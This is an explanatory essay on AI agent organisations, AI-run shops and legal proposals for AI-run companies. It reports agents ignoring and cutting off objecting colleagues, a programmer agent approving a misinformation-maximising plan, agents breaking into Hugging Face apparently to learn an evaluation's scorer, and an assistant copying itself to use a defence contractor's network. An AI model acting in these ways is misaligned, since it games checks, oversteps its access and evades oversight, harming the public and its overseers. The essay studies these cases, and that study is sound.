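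An AI grader may score cautious wording too highly. To check this, the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the organisations' 0.38, while the AI grader gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap in the human ratings was somewhat smaller. Their ratings of individual proposals agreed only moderately with the grader's (a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so the average gap is more trustworthy than the score of any one proposal. The raters were crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, and had no special training in ethics.

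### Divided tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. One cause was the division of the work. A manager who splits up a task writes a short description of each part, and the agent doing that part tends to overlook anything the description omits. Agents that could see the whole project raised ethical concerns, but agents asked only to search the web or prepare a financial forecast did so without considering them.

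In 30 of 50 runs of the news task, the single agent combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters or articles from unverified sources. The software teams relied on a language model's predictions alone in 37 of 50 runs, and they almost never included explicit safeguards.

The agents also failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails from agents who objected, then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a programmer devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another programmer to approve it. The second had written a more balanced method, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests. The researchers tried adding extra review, but it did not close the gap.

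Human firms have the same problems. The safety officer, the engineer and the accountant who each signed one part of a form together bought a guard that none of them believed in. But an employee whose colleagues stop answering his emails can still go to a regulator or a newspaper. The agents in the consultancy had nowhere else to take their objections, so those who went along with the plan could finish it without the objectors. Members' refusals restrain an organisation less when it can easily work around them.

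Reading transcripts is a reasonable way to find possible causes, but it cannot show how much each one contributed. A stronger test would change one thing at a time, for example by writing the ethical constraints into every subtask and measuring how far the gap closed. The researchers did vary the consultancy's structure, sampling 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none. They found that the gap did not depend strongly on the structure.

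### Results with other models

The results were different for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
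| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis settings, the ethics gap between single agents and organisations almost disappeared, because the organisations' scores improved while the single agents' scores hardly changed. The organisations also lost nearly all of their business advantage, which suggests that much of it had come from proposals and programs that a more scrupulous organisation would not produce. In the news task, the new model raised the ethics scores of single agents and organisations by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

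The gap was again large with Claude Sonnet 4, another of Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. With GPT-4.1, single agents and organisations both scored low on ethics. With GPT-5-mini, single agents got much better business results than organisations, whose agents often failed to follow basic instructions such as how to format an email. Claude's constitution is not an obvious standard for OpenAI's models, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against principles from a document that OpenAI publishes. A difference appeared in only some tasks. The difference was 1.4 points for the bank that wanted higher profits and 0.3 points for a task about valuing an acquisition.

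These results show that AI organisations do not always behave worse than their members, but they also suggest that a team of well-behaved agents will not necessarily behave well. A company that has tested one agent still has to test the team, and retest the team when it changes the model.

### A shop with an AI shopkeeper

The 12 tasks were simulations, and the agents never had to deal with a customer. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions to generate profits from popular products and to avoid letting its balance fall below zero.

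Claudius lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value, and at one point it had an identity crisis. Its official goal was profit, but its decisions served its customers at least as much. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful to the people they talk to, and an instruction to make a profit was evidently not enough to override this training.

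The shop did better in a second phase, with newer models and more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius now had software for keeping track of customers. *Project Vend*, a news summary of the second phase, mentions an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash and another agent that produced merchandise. Because Anthropic changed the models, the software and the organisation at the same time, nobody can tell how much the chief executive contributed. The Decoder noted that the agents still made legal errors and that people could still manipulate them.

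The business was also tiny, with a sales target of $15,000 for one quarter. Conditions were unusually easy, because its customers worked for the company that had built the shopkeeper and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. In April 2026 Andon Labs tried something harder, opening a boutique on a San Francisco street with an AI shopkeeper called Luna, $100,000 in starting funds and a three-year lease. Luna's results over those three years, with rent to pay and strangers as customers, should be more informative than those from the office shop.

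### Companies that AI agents would run

Luna cannot own the boutique, because the law does not treat AI agents as persons. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagined a founder who uses agents instead of staff. One agent collects market data, another designs a product and a third writes forecasts for investors. If the forecasts are misleading, a human employee who wrote them might be guilty of fraud. Who is liable is less clear if an agent wrote them and the founder never checked them. Agency law already faces this problem with single agents.

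In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, a research organisation that investigated the break-in, thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is about how a court could decide which agent did what. In its opening story, a man's AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up his internet connection and consults several other companies' systems. Months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.

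They thought a court would need to trace an agent's actions to a person, but that punishing the person would often achieve little. Because owners use agents to avoid supervising every decision, they may have had no way to prevent the harm. The law should therefore also be able to penalise the agent. The agent need not feel anything for this to work, as long as it changes course when an action becomes more damaging to its goals.

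A penalty has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagined twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one will deter neither. A court would need to know which case applies, and it may be unable to tell with copies of an AI model.

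To get round the difficulty, Arbel and colleagues proposed a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. People named in a public register would own it, and AI agents would run it. Like Sutton's Hospital, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The owner would give a managing agent a secret digital key, and anything an agent did with that key would count as the company's act. The manager could also issue limited permissions, letting one copy inspect a network's settings and another spend up to $100.

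If an agent with the right permission broke the law, the A-corp would pay, even if the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, like shareholders today.

### Whose goals an A-corp would pursue

Every agent needs money and computing time, whatever its goal, and A-corps would hold both. Arbel and colleagues inferred that a managing agent would share control only with agents whose goals matched its own, because any other agent might spend the money on something else. In their example, one copy of an AI model has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul agent holds the key, so it might let the Copenhagen agent do no more than compare prices for a car to the airport.

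Managers would sometimes trust the wrong agent. A-corps whose agents worked toward conflicting goals would waste money, run out of computing time and disappear, while those with a consistent goal would survive. Arbel and colleagues concluded that an A-corp's goals would generally match those of its top AI managers.

An A-corp resembles the companies that Berle and Means described, in which shareholders had the financial interest but managers had the power. The owner of an A-corp could choose its first manager but might not know that manager's goals. Nelson and Winter's theory also gives reason for caution, because competition favours whatever keeps a firm in business, which may not be good for its owners or anyone else. Arbel and colleagues relied on A-corps' fear of losing assets to keep them within the law.

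That fear depends on how much an A-corp has to lose. Suppose it can earn an extra £10,000 by doing a job carelessly, but this causes £30,000 of damage, which it has an even chance of having to pay for. If it owns £100,000, the damage costs it £15,000 on average, more than it gains, so it should take care. If it owns only £8,000, a court can take at most £18,000, including the £10,000 it has just earned. Its average loss is then £9,000, so it makes more money by being careless. Losing everything would also end its work, which might deter a manager with long-term plans but not one whose task finishes next week.

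Arbel and colleagues had partial answers to this. Courts can already make owners pay if they gave their company too little money, and customers could refuse to deal with an A-corp that has few assets. But a pedestrian hit by an A-corp's automated van has not chosen to deal with it. Partly for this reason, they thought the law would eventually have to require AI agents to act through registered A-corps when dealing with the public.

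Copies of one AI model may not form a superorganism, even though they are as alike as clones and so might seem to meet Gardner and Grafen's condition for one. Arbel and colleagues argued that an agent may want a user to get help from anyone, or may want to provide the help itself, and that copies with the second wish would compete for the same money. In the consultancy experiment, agents running on one model and working towards one goal still cut off colleagues who objected. Those agents had no assets of their own to protect, so the experiment does not test the argument about competition directly, but it shows that a shared model and a shared task are not enough to make agents act as one.

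### Companies without employees

Jerry Davis, who teaches business and sociology at the University of Michigan, expected AI-run companies to pursue a more familiar goal, shareholder value. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) substituted it for the paper clips in the paperclip maximiser, which Stross had also borrowed. He thought the parts of such a company already existed and the only doubt was when it would arrive.

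Davis gave several examples from the United States. Some hospitals fill nursing shifts through apps that give each shift to the nurse who bids the lowest pay. Ride-hailing companies can offer two drivers in the same car park different pay for the same trip. In one study, 40 volunteers ordered the same groceries from the same shops at the same moment and were charged different prices. Davis feared that AI agents would use people's personal data to push wages down to the least each worker would accept and prices up to the most each customer would pay.

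These practices are real, but they all came from companies run by people. Company law does not require firms to maximise profit in everyday decisions, so an AI-run firm would pursue shareholder value single-mindedly only if someone built it to. Claudius was instructed to make a profit but gave its merchandise away. Davis's warning is more convincing when applied to the people who would set up such companies, since they could choose a system that bargains harder than any manager would dare to.

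He did not think the outcome was inevitable. Governments could extend employees' rights to contractors, limit price discrimination and require companies to disclose their owners, so that no AI system could be an owner. He also quoted the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who warned that American states compete for registration fees and that a company can easily move to the state with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues thought governments could counter this by controlling access to American markets and to computing power.

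A company without employees can still depend on many people. By Davis's figures, the delivery firm DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who work as contractors, or about 340 drivers for each employee. Software handles much of the drivers' hiring, pay and dismissal. They are not members of the firm in the sense used here, but nothing would be delivered without them. They can turn down a delivery, although the app can then offer it to another driver.

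Large firms are still far from running without people, even if that only means having no employees. DoorDash has automated more of its business than most firms have, but it still needs thousands of employees. Small firms can get closer because a founder can now delegate market research, programming and sales material to AI agents. She still decides the company's purpose, signs its contracts and answers for it in court. If she incorporates it in Delaware, the law also requires its directors to be human.
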